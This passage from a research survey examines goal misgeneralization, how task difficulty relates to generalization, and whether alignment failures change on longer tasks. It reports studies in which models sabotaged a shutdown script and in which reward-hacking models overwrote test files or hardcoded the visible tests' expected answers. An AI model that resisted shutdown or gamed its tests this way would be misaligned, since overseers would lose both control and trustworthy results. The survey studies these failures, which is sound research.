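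Practical methods only approximate the adversary. They keep a store of levels with high estimated regret, train the agent on them, and replace them when new levels have higher regret. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the stored levels, such as moving a wall. One estimate of regret is the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a level minus its current average return on that level. The researchers also tried calculating the best possible return exactly, which is feasible only in simple environments.

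In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods avoided misgeneralization when alpha was 1%. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three gridworlds at every alpha above zero, even with one distinguishing level in 100,000. When alpha was zero, it succeeded if its edits could create distinguishing levels and failed otherwise.

In Keys and Chests, however, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than training on random levels. Chests are scarce on the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom gets a high return there by chance, and its highest return so far can be far below what is possible. In the corridor, for example, if an agent has never reached the coin on the left, its highest return and its current return are both 0, so its estimated regret is also 0. Random play has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching that coin in each episode, or about one in a million in the corridor of 41 cells.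 The remedy can therefore fail when an environment is harder to explore.

Training on the levels where the agent scores worst is also a mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, and for most values of alpha, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable because walls blocked the way to the cheese. The agents didn't learn to solve even ordinary levels. An impossible level produces a low score but no regret, because no policy could do better.

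Armstrong and colleagues instead used their proprietary algorithm, ACE, to produce two candidate goals in CoinRun. ACE compared the training levels with images from 50 new levels for which it had no reward information. A person then chose the right goal by looking at an example of each. After more training on that goal, the agent collected 71.70% of randomly placed coins. An agent that pursued the average of both candidates collected 65.42%. These gains came from information about the goal, not from an easier game.

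### The mirror image of a corridor

This argument is ours, not the papers'. If we reflect the corridor's training level, the coin moves from the right to the left. Both levels have 21 states, a diameter of 20 and an estimated effective horizon of 10. In both, the agent sees the whole state, and random play finds the coin once in 1,024 episodes. Yet an agent that has learned to go right scores 1 on the original level and 0 on the reflected one.

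Any measure calculated from a single level gives both levels the same value, unless it depends on which direction we call left. The agent's score can therefore fall from perfect to zero without any change in difficulty. Difficulty can also rise without affecting the score. In the 41-cell corridor with the coin on the right, random play is about a thousand times less likely to succeed, but "go right" still gets a perfect score.

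The same reasoning applies to any two goals that give the same rewards throughout training. A difficulty measure depends on the states, transitions, observations and rewards. If these are all the same for both goals, the measured difficulty is too, so we can't use it to predict which goal the agent will learn.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a related lemma. Suppose two goals have exactly the same best policies in training, but the best policies for the second goal do very badly on the first goal in some new situation. If training may produce any robustly capable agent that is optimal on the training levels, then it may produce one that misgeneralizes. This is because an agent that is good at the second goal everywhere also behaves optimally for the first goal in training.

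Goals can be ambiguous even when there is almost nothing to learn. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns to book flights by inferring three weights from a customer's past choices, one each for price, stops and night travel. The customer's true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The weights 1, −5 and 2 fit the same choices, but they make the assistant seek out expensive night flights.

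Alpha avoids the problem because it takes the proxy goal as an extra input. This is also its main practical weakness, since researchers can't calculate alpha for a proxy they haven't thought of.

IRT avoids it differently, by using the results of trained agents. If every agent in the population trained with the coin on the right and learned to go right, they all fail when it is on the left. IRT then rates the left-coin level as so hard that it has no finite difficulty, even though it is the mirror image of one they all pass. This rating is a useful warning, but IRT treats every failure as a sign that the agent's ability is too low for the level. An agent that walks straight to the wrong end gets the same score as one that can't walk. To tell them apart, we would also have to record whether each agent achieved the proxy goal, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did in two of their gridworlds.

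### How difficulty could still matter

The mirror argument shows that difficulty measures can't identify the learned goal, but it leaves open whether difficulty influences that goal. For example, agents might learn the proxy goal more often in the harder of two environments even if both have an alpha of zero.

Langosco and colleagues give a reason to expect that a harder environment can change which goal an agent learns. They think agents tend to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, because the proxies depend on simpler features or because the agents achieve them more often. They compare this with human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about things like food and love. A goal that is hard to achieve directly often has many easier subgoals.

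For example, we could put a key two cells to the right of the corridor's starting point and reward the agent only for opening a box at the right-hand end, which requires the key. Random play picks up the key in about 55% of episodes and opens the box in 1 of 1,024. In the corridor of 41 cells with 20 steps, the figures are about 66% and one in a million. The longer corridor makes the intended goal of opening the box much rarer, but the subgoal of picking up the key slightly more common. We can't tell from this calculation whether the agent would come to pursue keys for their own sake, because that depends on the learning algorithm.

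Difficulty could also matter by increasing ε. With a fixed amount of training, an agent in a harder environment will usually end up further from the best possible return. Under the theorem, a larger ε allows misgeneralization at a larger alpha. Results from Cheese on a Dish give some indirect support for this. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended standard training beyond 200 million steps, misgeneralization gradually disappeared when alpha was 0.1%. At lower values of alpha, extra training helped less, and even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

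Greater difficulty could also make goal misgeneralization less common. Langosco and colleagues list robust capabilities as a precondition for it, because an agent that has learned only a fixed sequence of actions will fail in a new setting. If CoinRun were so hard that agents died at the first monster, we could not tell whether they were heading for the coin or the wall.

### Varying difficulty while holding alpha fixed

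To separate these effects, an experiment would have to change an environment's difficulty without changing alpha. We found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that does this.

The closest evidence is from 2023, when Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the maze. The computing time for one training run fell from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, mainly because the agents needed less experience. Alpha was zero in both versions because no training level separated colour from shape. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so a large drop in learning difficulty did not remove the preference. But the researchers also changed the maze's size and layout and the objects' appearance, and any of these changes could have hidden an effect of difficulty.

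Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed how often the input marked the dish and compared agents at the same alpha. This change made the proxy more prominent but did not make the maze harder.

Brown and Young varied the order of training instead. All their mazes were 8 × 8, and each stage of training lasted three million steps. They trained 12 agents on a single goal object and 96 on two objects, one after the other. Agents kept some of their preference for the first object's features, even when the second object did not share them. If the two objects shared a feature, such as shape, agents learned to value the second object's other features much less. Agents with the same final task ended up with different preferences because of what they had learned earlier.

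Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these preferences. Each feature has a value, and training on an object raises the values of its features until the object as a whole is attractive enough. In the simplest case, where all values start at zero, training on object g gives another object x the value

v(x) = (1/τ) × (x · SSᵀg) / ‖Sᵀg‖²

Here x and g are lists of the objects' features, and τ sets how strongly the agent comes to prefer its training goal. The matrix S describes how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. The second factor measures how similar the two objects appear to the agent. Brown and Young fitted the model's 57 parameters to 298 agents. For agents left out of the fitting, the model predicted preferences better than versions that omitted either earlier training or confusion between features.

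The formula has no term for maze size or path length, but both were the same for every agent, so the omission isn't evidence that they don't matter. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of objects, so some differences between agents may be due to the random seed.

A direct test could use Cheese in the Corner with alpha fixed at 1%, on boards of several sizes. For each size, researchers would train many agents with different seeds and count how many of the competent ones go to the corner. They could run the test twice, first with the same number of training steps for every board, then with training continued until every agent was equally close to the best possible return. If larger boards produced more misgeneralization only in the first run, the reason would probably be that harder boards left agents less fully trained. If they produced more in both runs, the more likely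 explanation would be that harder goals themselves lead more agents to learn proxies.

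## Do skills learned in easy settings carry over to harder ones?

An agent has to act competently in a harder setting before we can tell which goal it pursues there. Whether its skills carry over depends on what makes the setting harder. Researchers have tested this with more distant goals, more noise, and questions that other models get wrong more often.

### Distant goals after training on near ones

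*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* studies agents that are given a goal state as input and have to reach it. A policy generalizes over the horizon if learning to reach all nearby goals is enough for it to reach distant ones. This would save a lot of training, because an agent is much more likely to reach nearby goals by chance. In the corridor, random play reaches a cell two steps away in 1 of 4 two-step attempts, and a cell ten steps away in 1 of 1,024 ten-step attempts.

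The central idea is planning invariance. Suppose a planner breaks up a long route by picking a waypoint w on the way to the goal g. A policy is invariant to planning if it takes the same action in state s whether we give it the goal or the waypoint:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

One way to get such a policy is to have the agent learn the distance from every state to every goal, then always take the action that brings it closest to the goal. The learned distances d have to satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a waypoint is never shorter than the direct distance:

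d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

The distance from s to g may differ from the distance back, since climbing onto a ledge can take longer than dropping off it.

The proof repeatedly doubles the distance over which the policy is known to be optimal. Suppose the policy is optimal whenever the goal is less than c away. If a goal is less than 2c away, some waypoint on a shortest route to it is less than c away. The policy acts as if it were heading for that waypoint, which it already does optimally. Because the waypoint is on a shortest route to the goal, each step is also optimal for reaching the goal. The policy is therefore optimal up to 2c, and by the same argument up to 4c, 8c and so on.

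Suppose any cell in the corridor can be the goal, and the agent has learned to reach every cell within two steps of any starting cell. If the goal is ten cells to the right, a planning-invariant agent heads for the cell two steps to the right and keeps going. An agent that isn't planning-invariant might go left whenever the goal is more than two cells away, and nothing in its training would have discouraged this.

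The proof assumes that the policy is optimal for nearby goals everywhere and that there are no states beyond those it has mastered. It therefore covers new combinations of start and goal, but not new places. An agent trained in the shorter corridor has never visited 20 of the cells in the 41-cell one, so the proof does not apply there. Nor does it apply to many of the harder settings researchers care about, such as larger mazes.

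Planning invariance is not enough without the first assumption. An agent that moves at random acts the same way whatever goal or waypoint we give it, so it is perfectly invariant to planning, but it often fails to reach even nearby goals.

### How far did success hold?

Real agents make mistakes, so their success falls with distance. The paper measures this with η, the fraction of its success rate that an agent keeps each time the distance doubles. It also defines an agent's reach, which adds up the success rates over all distances, with the starting distance as the unit. If success at the starting distance is perfect, then in the worst case

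reach = 1 + η + 2η² + 4η³ + …

This sum is infinite if η is at least 0.5. The table shows what different values of η imply.

| η | Success at 2 times the distance | At 8 times | At 64 times | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | Infinite |
| 0.8 | 80% | 51% | 26% | Infinite |

An agent can have infinite reach and still fail at almost all distant goals. With an η of 0.5, it fails at 98% of goals that are 64 times as far away, and its reach is infinite only because there are so many distant goals to add up.

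The first experiment used a small maze and recordings of 3,000 random walks of 50 steps each. Only 14% of possible start and goal pairs had a recorded path between them. One agent estimated distances directly from the recordings. Another also corrected its estimates, replacing each distance with the shortest total through any waypoint until the triangle inequality held everywhere. The second agent succeeded almost as often with distant goals as with near ones. Its correction method is close to Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to calculate shortest paths, so the result mainly illustrates the theory.

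The researchers then trained neural networks in the same maze. Networks that measured distance as a straight line between two learned representations had an η of about 0.5. A method called CMD-1, whose network always satisfies the triangle inequality, had an η of about 0.8. Networks that benefited less from an added planner also kept more of their success at twice the distance, as the theory predicts.

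In a harder test, a simulated four-legged "ant" trained with goals at most 10 metres away and then had to reach more distant ones. Some skill carried over, and how much depended on both the learning algorithm and the type of network, but no method generalized perfectly. CMD-1 also had a higher η than a standard network in an ant maze and with a simulated humanoid, where the tests went up to 50 metres.

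These values of η need careful interpretation. One comparison in the ant maze and humanoid tests was between 5 and 10 metres, which is within the training range. Since η is a ratio, an agent whose success rate falls from 2% to 1% has the same η as one whose success rate falls from 100% to 50%. The agents were also told which state to reach, so the results provide little evidence about agents that have to work out their goal from rewards.

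### More noise

Skills learned with little noise may not carry over to noisier settings, even when skills learned with more noise carry over to quieter ones. *An Optical Control Environment for Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes a simulated task with easy, medium and hard modes, which differ in their amount of noise. Policies trained in the hard mode also did well in the other two, while policies trained in easier modes did worse when the noise increased. This is probably because an agent trained with a lot of noise has already been in most of the situations that arise with little noise.

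Results from language models suggest that training only on the hardest levels available doesn't work in general. It would work if harder settings always contained the easier ones in this way.

### Training on one band of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used item response theory to define "harder". They collected published results for 4,354 to 5,870 language models on each of six question sets covering areas such as mathematics, science and multi-step reasoning. They fitted the one-parameter item response model to each set and sorted its questions by difficulty into ten equal bands. To check the bands, they tested newer language models whose results were not used in the fit. These models' accuracy also fell steadily from the easiest band to the hardest.

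They then fine-tuned seven language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each on a single band, using supervised learning from correct answers. They tested each fine-tuned model on the other nine bands and compared its accuracy with the original model's.

The gains were usually largest in neighbouring bands and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects, models trained on the easiest band did well on other easy bands, but their performance dropped quickly from the middle of the scale upwards. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest bands did worse on easy questions than they had before fine-tuning.

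The pattern varied by dataset and model. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on any band made almost no difference. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, skill carried over moderately well in Qwen models but hardly at all in Llama models.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The smallest set has 756 questions, or about 76 per band, and an accuracy near 50% on 76 questions has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. All the runs also used the same random seed. The results for MMLU-Pro are more reliable because each of its bands contains about 1,200 questions.

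IRT doesn't distinguish faulty questions from hard ones, so the hardest bands may also contain questions with wrong or ambiguous answers. Training on such questions could damage a model's performance on easy ones for reasons that have little to do with difficulty in the ordinary sense.

### Why did earlier studies disagree?

According to Kordi and colleagues, Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models fine-tuned on easy data often did about as well on hard problems as models fine-tuned on hard data. Sun and colleagues found in the same year that language models trained on easy problems do not necessarily generalize to harder ones, but that reward models, which judge answers instead of writing them, can.

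Kordi and colleagues think part of the disagreement comes from how people rate difficulty. Earlier studies often used school grades, expert ratings or the number of reasoning steps, which barely matched the IRT difficulties in most of the question sets. The highest rank correlations were 0.56, for answer length in MATH (a set of competition problems), and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. In MATH, the correlation with reasoning steps was −0.08. If these measures are poor predictors of what is hard for a model, an "easy" training set and a "hard" test set may be about equally hard for it, and good results on the test set would then be unsurprising.

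This can't be the whole explanation, because Kordi and colleagues' overview lists Hase and colleagues as using measures based on both humans and language models. The number of difficulty bands may also matter. With only two bands, easy and hard, many of the hard questions are just above the dividing line, and skill carries over best between neighbouring bands.

The two studies also made different comparisons, so both results can be true. Hase and colleagues compared training on easy data with training on hard data, whereas Kordi and colleagues compared fine-tuning on one difficulty band against not fine-tuning. If fine-tuning on any data barely helps with hard questions, as in ARC, easy data will look as good as hard data.

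Kordi and colleagues also used a different training method, testing only supervised fine-tuning, so the finding about reward models doesn't contradict theirs. They cite a 2025 study by Pikus and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on the hardest examples worked better than using all the data.

We can only infer how this applies to mazes or platform games. The levels of a game share rules and controls, so an agent that learns to jump on an easy level can use the same skill on a hard one. Two MMLU-Pro questions may have nothing in common except their format, so skill might carry over better between game levels than between MMLU-Pro questions. Researchers could test this with the same design, by estimating the difficulty of each level from many agents' results, then training agents on one band of difficulty and testing them on the others.

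### Rating what a task demands

A single difficulty scale can't show why a task is hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a task is and how much work it contains. For example, ten simple sums need no more mathematical ability than one, but they offer more chances to make a mistake.

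Each scale runs from 0 (the task doesn't need this ability) to 5 or more. A language model rates the tasks using written descriptions and examples of each level. For instance, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only tasks that demand no more than that level on any other scale. Unlike an IRT ability, this number does not depend on which other models the researchers tested. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, we should expect the model to fail, because its ability on the second scale is too low.

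To test how well the ratings predict success, Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and ran 15 language models on them. For each model, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Its inputs were the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard it is to guess the answer. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question, a fine-tuned LLaMA language model and a random forest that used word embeddings.

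The table shows each predictor's AUROC, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test questions | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned LLaMA | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

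The ratings had no advantage over the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but their predictions worsened less as the questions became less familiar. On unseen benchmarks, the embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. The probabilities predicted from the ratings stayed fairly accurate there, with an average error of about 0.04.

Microsoft's article *ADeLe* reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This may give too favourable an impression, because the closest figures in the 2025 preprint are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on new questions from familiar tasks. On unseen benchmarks, their AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.82. Predictions were worse for o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, whose AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unseen benchmarks.

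Zhou and colleagues suggest that one reason is a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models still answered many level 5 questions correctly. The shortage also limits what we can infer from the results about harder settings. The unseen benchmarks differed from the training data but weren't necessarily harder. A random forest can't extend a trend beyond its training data, so its predictions for a much harder task would be similar to those for the hardest training tasks.

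The scales don't fully cover navigation either, and Zhou and colleagues tested only language models. For a maze, we would need other scales, such as the distance to the goal or the amount of hidden information. The approach could still be useful in reinforcement learning, because an agent may be able to handle some kinds of added difficulty but not others.

### Does the better method stay better?

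Procgen seems well suited to testing whether a ranking of training methods holds in a harder environment, because its games have an easy and a hard mode. According to *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the hard mode has larger worlds and more objects.

But researchers usually change the training as well. They typically use 200 training levels and 25 million steps in easy mode, and 500 levels and 200 million steps in hard mode. If two methods ranked in a different order in each mode, we would not know whether the cause was the harder levels, the larger number of levels or the longer training.

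Comparisons in hard mode are also patchy because it takes more compute. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that most earlier work focused on easy mode. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that its method, CLOP, beat a rival method, mixreg, in 10 of the 16 games in hard mode. But CLOP's most direct competitor, IDAAC, had no published results in that mode, so the paper could not show whether the two ranked in the same order there as in easy mode.

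A method can also lose its lead in a harder environment simply because its old settings no longer suit it. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) reports that a setting from earlier hard-mode work performed poorly in easy mode. The researchers then mostly reused their easy-mode settings in hard mode to save computation.

A very easy environment may also fail to reveal a difference between two methods. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021), a program searched for learning rules that worked well. With only CartPole, the pole-balancing task that random guessing can solve, it found a standard rule but without the discount on later rewards. When the researchers added LunarLander, it found the standard rule with the discount. Both searches reached the highest possible performance in their environments, so a test on CartPole alone would not have shown why the discount matters.

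### From five games to 57

The Atari games allow a broader comparison, since many researchers have published results for most of the 57 games in the standard set. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) looked for a small group of games that predicts an algorithm's median score on the full set. Using results from 62 algorithms, it tried every combination of five games. The best combination typically predicted the median to within about 10%.

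The choice of games mattered more than their number. A single game, *Name This Game*, explained 86% of the variation in the median between algorithms, compared with 76% for the seven games in the original DQN paper.

Aitchison and colleagues also used their five games to predict the median scores of four algorithms compared in a later paper. The predictions were too low by 19% on average, but the ranking was correct except that C51 and IQN swapped places, with predicted medians of 96 and 95 and true medians of 109 and 129. The researchers suggest that different game settings may explain the larger error. It may also be partly because they picked the best of millions of combinations using only 62 algorithms, which tends to make the original fit look too good.

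Scores in the five games were poor predictors of scores in the games that are hardest to explore, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Many algorithms do no better there than random play, so their results in other games help little in predicting which will succeed. In *Skiing*, where the whole score comes at the end, algorithms that did well in games such as *Frostbite* even tended to do worse. A ranking from ordinary games is therefore weak evidence about hard-exploration games, and Aitchison and colleagues recommend testing algorithms separately on those games if exploration ability matters.

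### Rankings across 114 datasets

A much larger study shows how easily algorithm rankings can change even when nobody has deliberately made the tasks harder. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten algorithms that learn from recordings instead of by trial and error. It used 114 datasets from areas including robotics, navigation and Atari, and tested up to about 200 combinations of settings for each algorithm on each dataset.

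They then drew thousands of random subsets from the 57 datasets with continuous controls, such as those for robots. The winner on a subset differed from the winner on all 57 about 25% of the time when the subset had 10 datasets, and about 15% of the time when it had 20. Many published comparisons use about a dozen datasets, so a sizable number of them might have had a different winner if the researchers had chosen other tasks of the same general kind.

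Omi and colleagues grouped the datasets by what had produced the recordings, such as people, trained agents or hand-written programs, and compared the groups' full rankings of the algorithms. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of algorithms that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between groups was about 0.17, meaning that two groups agreed on the order of about 58% of pairs on average. Random groups of the same sizes had an average τ of only about 0.26, or 63% of pairs, so most of the disagreement would have occurred anyway with so few datasets per group. The source of the recordings added a little more.

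For a given algorithm and dataset, changing the hyperparameters usually affected the score more than changing the random seed did. Careful tuning also reversed the ranking of two well-known algorithms, IQL and BCQ. Running more seeds with one set of hyperparameters, as researchers often do, would not have revealed this.

Omi and colleagues did not sort the datasets by difficulty, so we can't tell how much difficulty contributes to these reversals. But their results give a baseline for measuring its effect, because a ranking that changes between an easy environment and a hard one might also have changed between two easy ones.

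We have better reason to blame difficulty for a method's poor results when we know why the method should struggle. Tabular Q-learning handles *Breakout* badly because the game has millions of states, and ACCEL with estimated regret handles Keys and Chests badly because high returns are rare. Each problem is greater in the harder environment than in the easier one, so a researcher who had measured it could have anticipated the result.

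## Do alignment failures look the same on longer and harder tasks?

Most claims about unintended goals come from tasks short enough to watch from start to finish. A good CoinRun agent finishes a level in at most 500 steps, so researchers could see it run past the coin and work out which goal would explain this. A language-model agent may work on a software project for hours, which makes its goal much harder to infer from its behaviour. Its failures may also be different. If its mistakes on long tasks are mostly random, an agent that consistently pursues a proxy goal in a short maze is a poor model of how it will fail.

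### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all questions q:

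error-incoherence = Σ variance(q) / Σ error(q)

Suppose the coin in the corridor is on the left, and we score each run 1 if the agent reaches the coin and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent succeeds with probability p, bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, so error-incoherence is p.

| Agent | Success rate | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
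| Always goes right | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Picks an end at random | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Usually goes to the coin | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The agent that has learned the wrong goal has an error-incoherence of 0. The best agent has the highest error-incoherence, because its few errors are departures from its usual behavior. With several levels, the measure also depends on how the failures are spread across them. An agent that always passes one level and always fails another has an error-incoherence of 0, while an agent that passes each level half the time has 0.5, even though both succeed equally often.

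Hägele and colleagues used a squared error like this one for SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in software. They recorded which unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) each attempt passed. For multiple-choice questions, they used KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

error = KL(y ‖ f̄) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f)

The first term acts as bias² and the second is the variance. Here y is the distribution that puts all the probability on the right answer, f is the model's distribution in one attempt, and f̄ is the geometric mean of f over all attempts, rescaled to sum to 1. When each attempt gives a single letter, f̄ puts nearly all its probability on the most common letter. If that letter is right, nearly all of the model's error counts as variance, even if the model is wrong 40% of the time.

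The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Besides SWE-bench, the tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives.

### Longer attempts

On all of these tasks, errors were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, because models tend to reason for longer on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues used reasoning length as their measure of difficulty, after checking that accuracy fell as reasoning got longer.

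To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, they compared attempts at the same question. They split a model's attempts at each GPQA question at the median amount of reasoning, and its attempts at each SWE-bench task at the median number of actions. The longer and shorter halves had similar accuracy, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, meaning that its failures were less alike.

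This is good evidence that length and inconsistency are linked, but not that length causes inconsistency. A model's uncertainty between the options may lead it both to reason for longer and to give different answers. The pattern could also come from the questions rather than the models, if only one or two of the options can be supported by a short argument but all of them can be supported by a long one.

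The researchers also raised the models' reasoning budgets, which let them think for longer. This is closer to an experiment on length, and it slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget helps models notice and correct their mistakes. Averaging several answers also reduced error-incoherence, because it lowers variance in proportion to the number of answers and leaves bias unchanged. An agent usually can't do this with real-world actions, because it can't undo them and try again.

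### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues sorted MMLU questions into groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy.

The way the measure is defined may cause part of any rise. If a larger model's most common answer is right on more of the hard questions, more of its remaining error automatically counts as variance. Faulty answer keys could have the opposite effect on easy questions, because a model that always gave the true answer would make the same "error" every time on a question with a wrong key. The researchers assume that there are no faulty keys.

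Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the transformers got larger, bias shrank much faster than variance. They conclude that larger models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), the forum user RobertM objects that the small transformers had high bias because they lacked ability, not because they had a wrong goal. RobertM also points to the "Hot Mess" paper's results for Gemma 3 models, where error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

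### What do inconsistent errors imply about goals?

Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that is trying to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking, where an agent gets its reward without doing what the designers wanted, and about badly specified goals.

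RobertM's main objection is that the share of a model's error that comes from variance is weak evidence about its goals. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as extremely incoherent, but it is almost always right and could still be very good at pursuing a harmful goal, which is not what "incoherent" ordinarily suggests.

One of the paper's authors replied in the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. The author accepts that the team's blog post was sloppy in places, and the team revised it to stress that the measure concerns the type of error, not how often errors occur. But the author calls the link between length and inconsistency "extremely robust", and argues that an AI with a hidden goal would consistently bring about an outcome we don't want, so its failures would count as bias.

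That is true only if the test includes tasks on which the hidden goal leads to a wrong answer. When the coin is on the right, an agent that heads for the right-hand end makes no errors, so its error-incoherence is undefined. Like ordinary test scores, the measure can reveal a proxy goal only on levels that distinguish it from the intended goal. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no meaningful reward misspecification, and they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve if the training objective were badly specified. Their results are therefore weak evidence about agents like the one in CoinRun, whose training left the goal ambiguous.

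Others object that variance has several causes. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) argues that the measure lumps together failures with different causes and remedies. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, point out that even a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers if a question is ambiguous or if it has no preference between answers. In one earlier experiment, models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished their work. The sabotage mostly stopped when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, so the models had probably been interpreting an unclear instruction in different ways.

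Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that leave little room for ambiguity or indifference. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers into incompatible positions. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question on average. Graham and colleagues also report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size on Hägele and colleagues' data. The 175 questions are all short, so they don't test the effect of length.

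Models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour did much worse. When asked who it was, a model trained to write insecure code gave answers describing five incompatible identities. A high rate of misaligned answers therefore does not by itself show that a model has a stable goal.

### From an arithmetic game to harder programming

Reward hacking can be very consistent, and researchers can use small environments to study how it begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds one from an arithmetic game in which the model has to combine some numbers to reach a target, such as 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The model can edit both its solution file and the test file. The training reward is 1 if the test passes, so the model can also earn it by rewriting the test or changing the target. The true reward, which the researchers kept out of training, is 1 only if the model solves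 the original problem.

When eight models trained on this game with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack. The researchers then had models imitate about 15,600 solutions by o4-mini before reinforcement learning. o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer, but only 1.2% of these solutions were hacks. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B hacked in 96% of its attempts, though Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all.

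Khalifa and colleagues tested three of the trained models on ordinary programming problems from HumanEval and from LeetCodeDataset, which is harder and needs more complex algorithms. The table shows the share of solutions that were hacks, among those that passed the tests the model could see.

| Model after training on the game | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
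| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

Before any of this training, the first two models had rates of 4% and 3% on HumanEval. The hack also changed form. In the game, the Qwen2.5-7B model overwrote the test, while on HumanEval the trained models wrote code that returned the expected answers to the visible tests. The models carried over a tendency to exploit the reward rather than one particular trick.

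Khalifa and colleagues think the rates were lower on LeetCodeDataset because harder problems make hacking harder. They didn't measure the difficulty of either set or vary difficulty within one, so other differences between the sets could also explain the lower rates. A language model classified solutions as hacks or not, and its agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studied a more demanding case, training language models on coding environments with exploitable rewards, where the model works over many turns. It then tested the models on altered tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. The tests in these tasks contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by hacking or by treating the tested cases specially. Earlier training meant to give the models a particular character did not prevent reward hacking. The two benchmarks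 differ in many ways besides difficulty, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of difficulty.

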